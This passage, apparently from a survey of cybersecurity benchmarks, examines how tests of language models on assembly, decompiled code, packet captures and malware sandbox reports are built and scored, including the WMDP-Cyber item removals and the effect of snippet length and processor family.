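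The quiz listed 18 capabilities, such as deleting files or implementing a checksum. For each capability, the model judged two statements ten times each, one that the code had the capability and one that it didn't. A model that always answers "True" gets one statement in each pair right and scores 50%. Without the negated statements, it would get full marks on every capability that a program has.

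The program `dot_product` has none of the 18 capabilities, so every plain statement about it is false and every negated one is true. Given the code as written, the model answered 125 of 180 plain statements and 109 of 180 negated ones correctly. Given the stripped version, it answered 41 of the plain statements and 106 of the negated ones correctly. Assuming every wrong answer was the opposite word, the model answered "True" to 245 of the 360 statements about the stripped version.

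A tendency to answer "True" can't explain a score below 50%, because it loses as many points on one half of the pair as it gains on the other. The model accepted 139 statements that the stripped code did something and only 106 that it didn't, so it also tended to say that the code had whatever capability the question mentioned.

Negated questions can't expose this second habit if the program has the capability. When asked whether the stripped version of `pid_s` implemented a PID controller, the model answered correctly all 20 times, ten for each wording. But on the same question it got 0 out of 20 for the stripped `fir`, 0 out of 20 for `iir` and 3 out of 20 for `dot_product`. In nearly every answer it treated the code as a PID controller, which was correct for only one of the four programs. The success with `pid_d` is therefore much weaker evidence of recognition than it first appears. As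 with questions about flaws, the test needs programs for which the answer is no.

Small changes in wording also affected the model's answers. A second version of the PID question spelled out the abbreviation and added the word "classic" before "controller". For the stripped `pid_s`, the model correctly rejected the short negated statement all ten times, but the longer one only once.

In the last experiment, the researchers made 110 versions each of `delete_listen` and `pid_d`, replacing anything from none to all of the names and values with random ones. The more they replaced, the worse the model did on open questions, especially those about the program's purpose. The true/false scores showed no clear trend. A true/false question about a PID controller already suggests what the code might be, so a model can answer "true" without relying on anything in the code.

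These results come from a long-obsolete model, and current models are far better at reading code. The two habits are still worth checking for in any test with fixed answers, because they affect the score whatever the model's ability.

### Newer tests with fixed options

WMDP-Cyber has 283 assembly items, but few later benchmarks include multiple-choice questions about assembly or decompiled code. *BinMetric* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 items from 20 open-source C projects, but only 80 have a fixed list of answers. In each of the 80, the model sees a decompiled function without its original names and must choose the type of algorithm from a list that includes sorting, searching, hash, cipher, numerical methods and math.

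GPT-4 answered 83.75% of these items correctly, and the 12 models, all now old, averaged 53.23%. The list has at least eight categories, so guessing would score at most about 12.5%. Llama2-7B scored 15%, barely above that.

This task, which Shang and colleagues describe as a test of logical analysis, could equally be a test of recognition. The functions all come from one public library of standard algorithms, and the models were prompted not to explain their answers. A solver who sees two nested loops and a swap can choose "sorting" without knowing whether the function sorts upwards or downwards, or whether it works. Some categories also overlap, as they do in items about types of software flaw. For example, a function that solves an equation by repeated approximation could reasonably count as either "numerical methods" or "math".

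The two-answer questions in *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) can be much more demanding. Each one shows a model two programs and asks whether they always produce the same output. The benchmark has 2,400 pairs in four languages, including 400 pairs of x86 assembly programs that are 8 to 29 lines long. Half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The assembly pairs come from a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for a faster series of instructions with the same result. In one pair, the first program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the second does the same with a single instruction, `popcnt`. The answer key is unusually reliable because the tool has proved that these two programs always agree and, for the pairs that are not equivalent, has found an input on which they differ.

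A solver could still recognise that both of these programs count 1s and answer from memory. That is riskier when the second program is a failed attempt to speed up the first, because the two may look just as closely related but differ on only a few inputs. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 17 models, with 78.0% across all the languages. Li, Wei and colleagues also found that models tended to answer "inequivalent" when the two programs differed greatly in structure. An even balance of answers prevents a habit like this from raising the score, as with the true/false pairs in the Pop Quiz study.

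Tracing tests also exist for low-level code other than assembly. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) gives the model code in the form a compiler uses between source code and machine code, along with several statements about how the code runs. To pass, the model must pick out all the true statements and no false ones. This is close to a multiple-choice question with several correct answers.

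*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) leaves out the statements and asks directly for the program's state. It uses Python bytecode, simple instructions that keep their intermediate values on a stack. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, predicted the next instruction correctly 74.1% of the time, but the contents of the stack only 5.8% of the time. Predicting the next instruction is usually easy because most instructions lead to the next line. In the loop at the start of this section, for example, seeing that `dec` follows `add` is much easier than working out that `eax` holds 12 at that point.

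### Tests that grade text or code

Most recent tests of assembly reading are not multiple-choice. They include the tests in *REx86*, the assembly-to-C++ test in *Asm2SrcEval* (Hamedi, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of plain and deliberately disguised assembly in *OASIF* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the other five tasks in *BinMetric*.

| Source | What the model produces | How the answer is scored |
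|---|---|---|
| *REx86* | Comments, descriptions, missing instructions and answers to questions about x86 | Similarity to a reference answer |
| Hamedi and colleagues | C++ code | Similarity to the original code |
| Wang and colleagues | Descriptions and explanations | Marks from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.4 |
| Shang and colleagues, five of six tasks | Source code, function signatures, calls, summaries and assembly | Similarity to a reference; for assembly, also running it |

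Similarity to a reference answer is a poor measure of whether a model has understood a program. Suppose `total` starts at 0 and the reference for the loop is `for (int i = 5; i > 0; i--) total += i;`. A model that answers `total = 15;` has understood the code, but its answer shares few symbols with the reference. A model that writes the same loop with `-=` instead of `+=` gets -15, yet its answer matches the reference almost completely.

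Hamedi and colleagues tested five small models on about 700 samples but did not run the C++ that the models produced. The highest score on BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words or symbols, was only 0.09 out of 1. They write that the two largest models had the best similarity scores, but in their table the two smallest lead on all four similarity measures. Neither ranking shows which model translated the most programs correctly. *BinMetric* did run the assembly that models generated for 100 tasks, and on average fewer than 1% of a model's answers passed. It tests writing assembly rather than reading it, as does *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026), which uses the instruction sets of programming games.

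A free-text test can also include many recall questions. Of the 5,981 entries in the *REx86* dataset, 2,877 are questions GPT-4o wrote about the x86 language from manuals and textbooks, so nearly half test general knowledge of x86 rather than the ability to read a particular snippet. The best model's answers were 20.3% more similar to the references after it was trained on this dataset, but an average over all the entries can't show how much better it became at reading code.

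The same project tested the model with 43 people who had a piece of malware to analyse. With its help, they understood individual lines significantly better. The share who solved the task rose from 31% to 53%, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few participants (p = 0.189).

Wang and colleagues took 30 assembly snippets, made four disguised versions of each and wrote 450 questions with reference answers, which five experts checked. The disguises include fake branches, and loops flattened into a series of jumps. As in the Pop Quiz study, this design can show how much a model depends on the familiar look of code. Another language model marks the answers, rather than a word comparison, but it marks detail and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so a thorough answer with one wrong step could still score well.

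Other tests require models to recover information that the compiler removed. *REBENCH* (Won and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recover names and types from stripped programs for four processor families, and *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) covers function names and summaries. A name is partly the programmer's choice, so a model may understand a function without producing its original name. *REFORGE* adds that a single accuracy figure for optimised code can mislead, because optimisation also changes which functions are left to test.

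Benchmarks have continued to move away from answer options while using larger programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), for instance, gives models 262 reverse engineering tasks. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question about indirect calls in whole programs, which average 941 functions each. In an indirect call, the program looks up the address of the next function while it is running. The function that Ye and colleagues print contains one, `call qword ptr [rax+28h]`. That line doesn't identify the function it calls, and the code that put the address in memory may be far away.

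The model has to list the possible targets of every indirect call in a program. Yao and colleagues check the lists against calls they recorded while running the program. The model succeeds on a program only if its lists include every recorded target and no target the researchers know to be wrong. With tools to inspect the programs but not run them, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of the 100 stripped programs, GPT-5.6 Sol on 72% and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna on 23%. The true rates may be lower, since the recordings can miss some targets.

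The researchers also planted functions as distractors. These closely resemble real targets, but no indirect call ever reaches them. A model that picks targets only by their appearance is likely to include one, and the whole program counts as a failure if the model's answer contains even one planted function.

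## Questions about packet captures, raw bytes and logs

A network packet, like a compiled program, is a row of numbers. It is easier to read in one respect, because a public standard fixes what each number means by its position. The IPv4 header from the earlier question about TCP was:

```
45 00 00 3c 1c 46 40 00 40 06 b1 e6 ac 10 0a 63 ac 10 0a 0c
```

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
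| 1 | `45` | Version 4; header length of 5 four-byte units, or 20 bytes |
| 2 | `00` | No special priority |
| 3–4 | `00 3c` | Total length of the packet: 60 bytes |
| 5–6 | `1c 46` | Identification number: 7,238 |
| 7–8 | `40 00` | Routers must not split the packet |
| 9 | `40` | Time to live: 64 (each router subtracts 1 and discards the packet at 0) |
| 10 | `06` | Protocol: TCP |
| 11–12 | `b1 e6` | Checksum, for detecting damage to the header |
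| 13–16 | `ac 10 0a 63` | Source address: 172.16.10.99 |
| 17–20 | `ac 10 0a 0c` | Destination address: 172.16.10.12 |

Anyone who knows the format can answer a question about one of these fields by counting to the right byte and converting it from hexadecimal. A solver who miscounts can still get the right answer, because the seventh and ninth bytes are both `40` and reading the seventh by mistake still gives a time to live of 64.

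Other questions about the same bytes take more work. To answer "How many bytes follow the header?", a solver must read two fields and subtract the header length of 20 bytes from the total length of 60, which gives 40. A solver who forgets to subtract the header gets 60, and one who takes the header length to be 5 bytes gets 55.

"What will the checksum be after the next router forwards the packet?" is harder still, because the solver has to trace the effect of a change as well as know the layout. The ten two-byte numbers in the header, with any carry added back in, must add up to `ffff`. The router lowers the time to live from `40` to `3f`, which takes `0100` off the sum, so the checksum has to rise by the same amount, from `b1e6` to `b2e6`.

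### Raw bytes, decoded fields and summaries

Test writers can also let a tool do some of this work. TShark, the command-line version of the packet viewer Wireshark, prints the name and value of each field. Test writers can go further and condense many packets or events into a summary. If a question asks how many bytes a computer sent during a connection, a model given raw bytes must find the length in every packet, convert it and add up the results. A model given decoded fields only has to add the lengths, and a summary may already contain the total.

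Decoding changes the values as well as the layout. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) notes that TShark prints a header length of 20 where the packet holds a 5. The researchers wanted the original bytes, so they wrote a script to reverse the decoding. In all 11.4 million packets of their industrial traffic, the first byte was `45` and the protocol number was 6. A model could answer questions about the version, header length or protocol of any of these packets without reading the packet.

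Decoding a packet capture into text makes an answer key easier to check. The system in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) turns recordings of Wi-Fi traffic into text with numbered frames, so a program can check a claim about, for example, the status code in frame 126. Test writers could check their answer keys in the same way.

A flow record, a common type of summary, describes a whole exchange between two computers in one line. The records in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) have 17 fields, including the duration, the ports, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. They leave out the packets' contents and order of arrival, so a model can't tell from them which side ended the exchange.

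### Reading across packets

Some questions can't be answered from any single packet. Here are nine decoded ones:

```
No.  Source     Destination  Ports          Flags
1    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50122 > 22     SYN
2    10.0.0.9   10.0.0.5     22 > 50122     SYN, ACK
3    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50122 > 22     RST
4    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50123 > 23     SYN
5    10.0.0.9   10.0.0.5     23 > 50123     RST, ACK
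6    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50124 > 80     SYN
7    10.0.0.9   10.0.0.5     80 > 50124     SYN, ACK
8    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50124 > 80     RST
9    10.0.0.5   10.0.0.9     50125 > 443    SYN
```

How many TCP connections did the two computers establish? (A) 0 (B) 2 (C) 3 (D) 4

A TCP connection opens with a three-way handshake, in which one side sends SYN, the other replies with SYN and ACK, and the first side sends ACK. Here the first computer never sends that final ACK, so the answer is A. When a port accepts, the computer sends RST instead and tries another port, which is typical of a port scan. Counting the ports that accepted gives 2, counting every attempt that got a reply gives 3, and counting every SYN gives 4.

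If the task were only to identify the kind of activity, the run of different ports would be enough, but packet 1 alone would not, since an ordinary remote login can begin the same way.

*Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, November 2026) found that models sometimes made this kind of mistake, reporting completed handshakes in scan traffic even where the other computer had refused or ignored the connection. The researchers wrote 19 open-ended questions and computed the correct answers from the captures with a program. For the main experiment, they used ordinary office-type traffic from the public dataset CICIDS2017 and gave each model enough packets to fill 50%, 75% or 100% of the space available in its prompt.

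The best of the four models was Qwen 2.5 72B. With one line of decoded text per packet, it gave this share of completely correct answers:

| Questions about | 50% full | 75% full | 100% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP, which links IP addresses to hardware addresses | 86.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| IPv4 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| TCP and UDP | 65.0% | 38.3% | 30.0% |
| All 19 questions | 60.0% | 43.1% | 39.0% |

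In the first of five runs, these levels were 183, 269 and 363 packets. Looking up an address stayed about equally easy as the capture grew, but counting packets and following connections became much harder, and most of the TCP and UDP questions required one or the other. Strict marking partly explains the low IPv4 scores, because more than half of those answers were partly right.

Gosálvez-White and colleagues also gave the models only the fields of the protocol in question. This shortened the prompts by more than half on average and raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score at the fullest level from 39.0% to 46.3%. However, the TCP version left out the IP addresses, and without them a reader can't separate simultaneous connections that use the same ports, so the filter may have caused some of the remaining errors. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's on 95.1%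 of a sample of 608. A bigger limitation is that all four models tested belong to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are far behind current models.

Other recent tests are even less like a multiple-choice question about a packet. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) uses 17 scenarios from public forensic challenges because it found no public benchmark that paired raw traffic with vetted answers. A Llama model found 81% of the content in the official solutions, and most of the GPT models found 64–69%. The solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. *PLUME* (2026) includes a test where models predict the next Wi-Fi packet. A specialised model with 140 million parameters matched or beat two leading general-purpose models. Many fields barely change from one packet to the next, so a model can predict well without understanding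 much of the exchange.

A capture can also be too small for its question. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into practice tasks for AI agents, includes an audit of tasks in Wireshark. One task was to identify the busiest computers in a capture that contained only two, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. Adding two more answer options wouldn't help much, because a solver could rule out any address that doesn't appear in the capture.

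No one seems to have published a separate accuracy figure for the 298 Packet Dissection items in WMDP-Cyber. Developers report a single score for all of WMDP-Cyber, and a model could do well on that while reading packets badly.

### When the answer is not in the evidence

Nobody could tell from the nine packets above whether the port scan is malicious. An attacker looking for a way in could have sent them, but so could a company's own security team checking its servers. The creators of a dataset may know the answer because they ran the scan themselves. They can then label it correctly, and a test writer can copy the label into an answer key.

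The problem is worse with a single packet. In an example from *TrafficLLM* (2025), Gemini had to decide whether malware had produced a packet and, if so, which family. It answered that the packet looked like a DNS query (a request to look up an internet name) and that it couldn't tell more without further context. That may well be the best answer available, but it earns no credit on a multiple-choice test unless "cannot be determined" is listed as the correct option. *PAIEL* (Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related difficulty in explaining single packets from industrial and building-control systems. Its software extracts the command codes from a packet, looks them up in a database built from the protocol's specification and adds background documents before the model writes anything.

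An audit from October 2026 indicates how common the problem can be. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled 170,185 questions with fixed answers to train small models for security decisions. The questions cover 14 tasks. In five, the answer key is a label from the original dataset, such as whether traffic came from an attack. In the other nine, the model has to interpret a software tool's output or apply a rule stated in the question.

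Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI and cyber security independently answered 20 questions from each task without seeing the answer keys or any model's answers. They also recorded whether each question included enough evidence to answer it. Both considered the evidence sufficient for 179 of the 180 questions about tool output and stated rules, but for only 28 of the 100 that relied on dataset labels.

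The network traffic questions did worse than that average. They made up 40 of the 100 questions and came from two datasets, CICIoT2023 and ToN-IoT. Both reviewers found the evidence sufficient for only three of the 40. The reviewers agreed with each other on all 20 CICIoT2023 questions but differed from the answer key on six. On ToN-IoT, one reviewer matched the key on all 20 questions but rated the evidence sufficient for none, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence supported it.

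The same caution applies to models. After training, the 4-billion-parameter version of SecJev scored 91.7% on CICIoT2023 and 98.8% on ToN-IoT, where always choosing the more common answer would give 75%. It had clearly learned some regularity in the data. The scores don't show whether that regularity is a real sign of an attack that the reviewers missed or didn't trust, or a quirk of how the datasets' creators generated and recorded the traffic.

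The models were given measurements of traffic instead of packet bytes, so these questions don't test packet dissection. The other 60 questions with dataset labels were about vehicle messages and updates to machine-learning models. The figure of 28 in 100 shouldn't be applied to WMDP-Cyber, where the bytes contain the answer to a question about a header field. The risk is greatest when a question is about who sent the traffic, why, or with which malware.

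### Sandbox reports

Analysts often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. According to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), the log covers processes, files, network activity and changes to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. It also includes traces of the sandbox itself. A question about which addresses the malware contacted is fair only if the solver can tell the malware's activity from the sandbox's.

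The main multiple-choice test of this kind is the malware-analysis part of *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. The researchers ran five types of malware, including ransomware and password stealers, in a Windows 7 sandbox. A Llama model wrote questions about the sandbox reports, a model checked the questions, and security experts then reviewed every one and edited some. The final set has 609 questions, which can have several correct options. A model gets the point only if it selects all the correct options and nothing else.

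The models scored between about 23% and 34%, which is low but far above chance. Deason and colleagues calculate that random guessing would score 0.63% if the guesser also picked the number of options at random, or 4.3% if the guesser always chose exactly one. Cyber Security News reported the original scores as roughly 15% to 28%. A team at Microsoft then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025. The models tested are older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

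Many of the reports approach or exceed 128,000 tokens, so Deason and colleagues also tested an abridged version, which *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* puts at about 32,000 tokens. They found that abridging the reports made no statistically significant difference to any model's score, and concluded that the models mainly use a subset of the data.

The abridged reports still contain many of the sandbox's own conclusions, including its verdict, the name of the malware family and a list of attack techniques from the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. A model that relies on these is using another tool's analysis more than it is analysing the log.

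Answering the questions may not always require the report. Deason and colleagues give a simplified example with four questions. One is which Windows function is most indicative of process injection, a way of running code inside another program. The answer, `CreateRemoteThread`, is general knowledge among malware analysts, and the other three questions can also be answered without the report. The real questions may depend more on the report, since the instructions to the model that wrote them required answers derived from it. Deason and colleagues tested models with full and abridged versions of the report but not without it, so their results don't show how much the models depended on it.

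Deason and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not gain as much here as they do in mathematics and coding. They suggest that these models need more training on security problems. The gain may also be smaller because many of the questions require facts about Windows and malware, which a model can't learn by thinking for longer.

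## How authors choose the length and language of the snippet

A test writer who wants to use a flaw from a 2,000-line program has to decide how much of the program to include. The question needs enough code to determine the answer, which for the function `g` could mean including every function that calls it. But each extra line gives the experts who check the answer key more to read, makes an unnoticed second flaw more likely, and adds tokens that every tested model has to process.

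A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, used to put a hard limit on snippet length. For the Pop Quiz study, Pearce and colleagues chose code-davinci-001 mainly because its window held 4,098 tokens, when 2,048 was more common. Decompiling their program `delete_listen` lengthened it from about 55 lines to about 75, even though the decompiled listing omits the `#include` lines and puts several declarations on one line. Some of the added lines are a check against memory corruption that the compiler inserted in all three functions.

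Many models now accept 128,000 tokens or more, so almost any snippet fits. Longer snippets still take more computing time, especially with top-logit scoring, where the model writes no reasoning and nearly all the computation goes into processing the prompt.

### One function in three forms

The factorial function from the first section could look like this in C:

```
int f(int n) {
    int r = 1;
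    while (n > 1)
        r *= n--;
    return r;
}
```

The seven lines of assembly in that section correspond to 18 bytes of machine code:

```
b8 01 00 00 00 83 ff 01 7e 07 0f af c7 ff cf eb f4 c3
```

Token counts can be estimated by hand for cl100k_base, the tokenizer that OpenAI published for GPT-4. It first splits text into pieces by a fixed rule. For example, a piece never mixes letters with digits and never holds more than three digits. Each piece then becomes one or more tokens, so the text has at least as many tokens as pieces.

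| Form | Size | Tokens, at least |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 lines | 31 |
| Assembly | 7 lines | 52 |
| Hexadecimal | 18 bytes | 33 |

Assembly uses the most tokens because every instruction includes its registers, with a percent sign for each. The true count is probably a little higher, since a tokenizer is likely to split unusual words such as `imull`. Disassemblers often print the bytes and an address beside each instruction, which would push the total well over 80. With optimisation switched off, a compiler would keep `n` and `r` in memory and use roughly twice as many instructions.

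Under the same rule, random bytes need about two tokens each, so a full-sized network packet of 1,500 bytes would take about 3,000 tokens.

Real functions are often only a little longer than this one. Those in the dataset used in *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) averaged 374 tokens. The researchers shortened them to about 300 with a tool that also removed function and variable names, and they capped each function at 1,024 tokens, although the model could take 128,000.

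### The long items that WMDP-Cyber lost

On 23 April 2024, Li and colleagues announced that they had removed some WMDP-Cyber questions for being "excessively long", which made it difficult to evaluate models with a fixed batch size. A model processes all the questions in a batch together, and the software usually pads each one to the length of the longest. If 15 questions have 200 tokens each and one has 8,000, the batch takes up 128,000 token positions, of which only 11,000 hold text. A few such long questions can exhaust the computer's memory unless the tester makes every batch smaller.

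The category counts that Li and colleagues published before and after the change show where the cuts fell:

| Category | First release | Revised set | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Review | 410 | 283 | 127 (31%) |
| Function Review | 380 | 300 | 80 (21%) |
| Packet Dissection | 300 | 298 | 2 (1%) |
| All others | 1,135 | 1,106 | 29 (3%) |
| Total | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 (11%) |

The three categories with artifacts accounted for 209 of the 238 items removed, and their share of the set fell from 49% to 44%. Assembly lost the most, as expected from the number of tokens it takes up. The packet category lost hardly any, presumably because most of its items show a header or a short message.

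Li and colleagues removed the long items for convenience. Nothing in the announcement suggests that they were bad questions, and a tester could have run them one at a time. Li and colleagues gave no cut-off, so anyone writing new items for the set can't tell how long they can be. The shortened set is still the standard version. The Center for AI Safety's download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, says the questions were last updated on 27 April 2024.

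Scores rose after the cut, with GPT-4 going from 51.8% to 55.3%. Multiplying each percentage by the number of items in that version gives the number of correct answers before and after the cut. If no answers to the remaining items changed, the difference is the number of removed items that the model had answered correctly.

| Model | First release | Revised set | Removed items answered correctly |
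|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.8% of 2,225 = 1,153 | 55.3% of 1,987 = 1,099 | 54 of 238 (23%) |
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9% of 2,225 = 955 | 44.0% of 1,987 = 874 | 81 of 238 (34%) |
| Yi-34B | 45.8% of 2,225 = 1,019 | 49.7% of 1,987 = 988 | 31 of 238 (13%) |

Rounding in the published percentages could move each share by about one percentage point. GPT-4 appears to have done no better than guessing on the removed items, which would mean that the cut removed some of the benchmark's hardest questions.

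The result for Yi-34B casts some doubt on that. Someone guessing at random on 238 four-option items would get about 60 right, and would very rarely get fewer than 40. A score of 31 suggests that some of Yi-34B's answers to the surviving items changed. This could be because Li and colleagues repaired formatting and character-encoding errors in the questions in the same update, and in March had fixed a problem with how the options were shuffled. The evaluation seems to have changed too, because Yi-34B's score on MMLU, which the update didn't touch, fell from 72.9% to 72.6%.

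If repairs to the surviving items had gained Yi-34B just 29 correct answers, or 1.5% of the set, its estimated score on the removed items would have been 60, the same as guessing. The same gain for GPT-4 would raise its estimate from 54 to 83, or 35% of the removed items. The long items may well have been harder than average for GPT-4, but the published totals aren't enough to tell by how much, or whether length was the reason. They do show that scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

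### Rules for choosing snippets

Authors seldom say how they chose the length of a snippet. SecEval describes its method in some detail but gives no rule for length, which resulted from how the questions were generated and filtered. GPT-4 wrote questions from one textbook section, or one attack technique from a catalogue, at a time. It was then used to remove questions that were too simple or not self-contained. Questions were also dropped if GPT-4's answer, given the source text, differed from the key.

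A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists question lengths from 78 to 888 characters. The C version of the factorial function has about 80 characters, so the longest question could hold ten copies of it. The source material, rather than a lack of space, evidently keeps code out of SecEval, since guidelines and product manuals consist mostly of prose.

The character counts also leave out the answer options, which sometimes contain the code. In one SecEval item, the options are code snippets, and the test-taker must pick the ones that do *not* have a hard-coded cryptographic key. A limit on the length of the question alone wouldn't filter out an item like that.

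An explicit rule does exist in Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of how well language models turn compiled programs back into source code. They started with 2,134 C functions from a public collection and kept the 1,324 that compiled and passed their tests on every processor in the study. From these they chose 500, spread evenly over the different values of a measure called Halstead difficulty:

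D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

Here η₁ is the number of distinct operators, η₂ the number of distinct operands (variables and constants), and N₂ the number of times operands occur. Without its first line, type names and punctuation, the factorial function has six distinct operators (`=`, `while`, `>`, `*=`, `--` and `return`) and three distinct operands (`r`, `n` and `1`). The operands occur seven times in all, so D = 6/2 × 7/3 = 7.

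A long function that repeats the same simple operation many times can score lower on this measure than a short, dense one. The measure doesn't include the values a solver has to track, so it is at best a rough guide to how hard tracing will be. `f(3)` and `f(30)` have the same D, but tracing the first takes 2 passes through the loop and the second takes 29. Still, a rule like this would show readers that a benchmark's authors hadn't chosen snippets only for being short.

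### Does longer code lower the score?

How a longer snippet affects accuracy depends on what the extra code is. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) reports an experiment with items from CRUXEval, a test in which models predict a function's output. The researchers surrounded each function with more and more unrelated ones, in random order, but didn't change the function or its input. Accuracy fell as the prompt grew, most of all for small models. Since the correct answer stayed the same, the irrelevant code must have caused the decline.

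The position of the relevant code can also matter. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) varied file size and the position of the flaw, and found that models were worse at locating flaws in larger files and flaws that came later in a file. The files were all under 30,000 characters, short enough to fit in the smallest context window among the models, so every model could take in the whole file.

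Studies that compare naturally long functions with naturally short ones disagree. *VulnLLMEval* (2024) found no clear relationship between length and the detection of flaws. *SoK* (2025), on the security of AI coding tools, found that models did better on longer functions, which it attributes to the extra context in longer code. It also found that a flaw's position made no difference.

That may be right, but longer functions differ from shorter ones in other ways. A long function may contain more code that looks like a flaw, so a model calls it vulnerable more often, catching more real flaws but also raising more false alarms. The literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) cites a study in which Llama models raised more false alarms on longer code, but DeepSeek models raised fewer.

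*Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) tested the effect of code length while keeping the share of vulnerable samples at 20%. The researchers sorted code into eight length bands, up to 1,024 tokens, and drew 10,000 samples for each. They trained Llama 3.1 on these sets and found that its F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number, fell somewhat as the code got longer. Changing the proportion of vulnerable samples had a much larger effect.

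None of these experiments used multiple-choice security items. The CRUXEval result is the most useful for a test writer because it separates lines that affect the answer from lines that don't. Padding `g` with unrelated functions would make the item harder by testing whether the model can find the right code, while adding the functions that call `g` could make it fairer.

### Why C, x86 and Python

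Pearce and colleagues gave two reasons for using C. Real malware and industrial control software are typically written in C or translated into it before compilation, and decompiled C differs from its source far more than decompiled Java or Python does, which made it the harder test for a model. The second reason suits a study of reverse engineering, where the model has to work without some of the information in the source. It wouldn't justify choosing C for an item that prints the original source.

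Writers of security questions have other reasons to use C. It lets a program write outside its own memory, which leads to flaws like the one in `g`. They can also draw on existing collections of C code, such as Juliet. The generator that Li, Branco and colleagues wrote for *SV-TrustEval-C* used Juliet files covering 82 types of flaw to produce 2,583 variants that compile. A test built on such a collection uses the collection's language as well as its labels.

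A writer can run a Python snippet immediately to find the correct answer, and a few lines can do a lot. Teaching material also provides questions, such as those Savelka and colleagues used. But `g` has no close equivalent in ordinary Python, because integers grow as needed and the language manages memory automatically.

Habit seems to have a lot to do with which processor authors choose. Kohli and colleagues surveyed 18 methods for recovering source code with language models. Thirteen had been tested only on x86-64, the 64-bit version of x86 used in most PCs and servers, and two didn't report a processor. Fourteen dealt only with C. Tools and training data for x86-64 are plentiful, and using the same processor as other researchers makes results easier to compare. Li and colleagues don't say which processors or languages the WMDP-Cyber artifacts come from.

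### ARM and firmware

ARM processors run most phones and many smaller devices, so a benchmark without ARM assembly omits much of the firmware that analysts examine. It is less clear whether ARM assembly is harder for a model to read.

ARM code should be easier for models than x86 code because its instruction set is simpler and more regular. Ye and colleagues give this as the reason their purpose-built model described ARM functions better than x86 ones, with an average BLEU score of 28.7 against about 26.2. But general-purpose models have probably seen much more x86 code in training, which may make x86 easier for them. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) suggests this is why CodeLlama preserved the meaning of disguised x64 programs noticeably better than that of ARM programs. The processor made much less difference to the results of reasoning models in the same study.

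Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, general-purpose models wrote slightly better summaries for MIPS, a much rarer processor family, than for x86 or ARM. But the gap was about one point on a 100-point scale of word overlap, so it may mean very little.

In the largest comparison, Kohli and colleagues compiled their 500 functions for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without symbol names, which makes 45,000 samples. A model succeeded if the source code it recovered compiled, ran and passed the original function's tests. The best method, Agent4Decompile, succeeded on 58% of all samples but only 41% of those in Thumb-2, a compact ARM instruction set common in microcontrollers. Code for larger ARM processors was easier to recover, so "ARM" is too broad a label for a test that only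 includes code for phones.

Success also fell steadily from no optimisation to the highest level. Results from other tasks are less consistent. Ye and colleagues' model scored about three BLEU points lower on ARM at the highest level they tried than at the lowest, but almost the same on x86. In *REBENCH*, models recovered so few types from x64 programs, with F1 scores below 0.04 out of 1 at every level, that the scores could hardly fall further. An author who reports a single accuracy figure for assembly should at least state the optimisation level at which the code was compiled.

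Decompiling an artifact hides most of the differences between processors. Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the same 100 samples in four forms: hexadecimal, assembly, the decompiler's intermediate notation and decompiled code. The model did best with decompiled code on all seven measures. Decompiled code therefore suits an item about what a program does, but an item meant to test knowledge of ARM has to show the assembly, because the decompiler would otherwise have already translated the ARM instructions.

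### Rust, Go and other languages

Decompilers are much less helpful with programs that weren't originally written in C. To measure the effect, Kohli and colleagues took 50 C functions and had Claude Fable 5.1 translate them into five other languages. They checked that each translation passed the same tests, compiled everything for x86-64, and asked Gemma 4 31B to recover the code from the decompiler's output, with one chance to fix compilation errors. The model had to write either in the original language or in C.

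| Original language | Success in that language | Success in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

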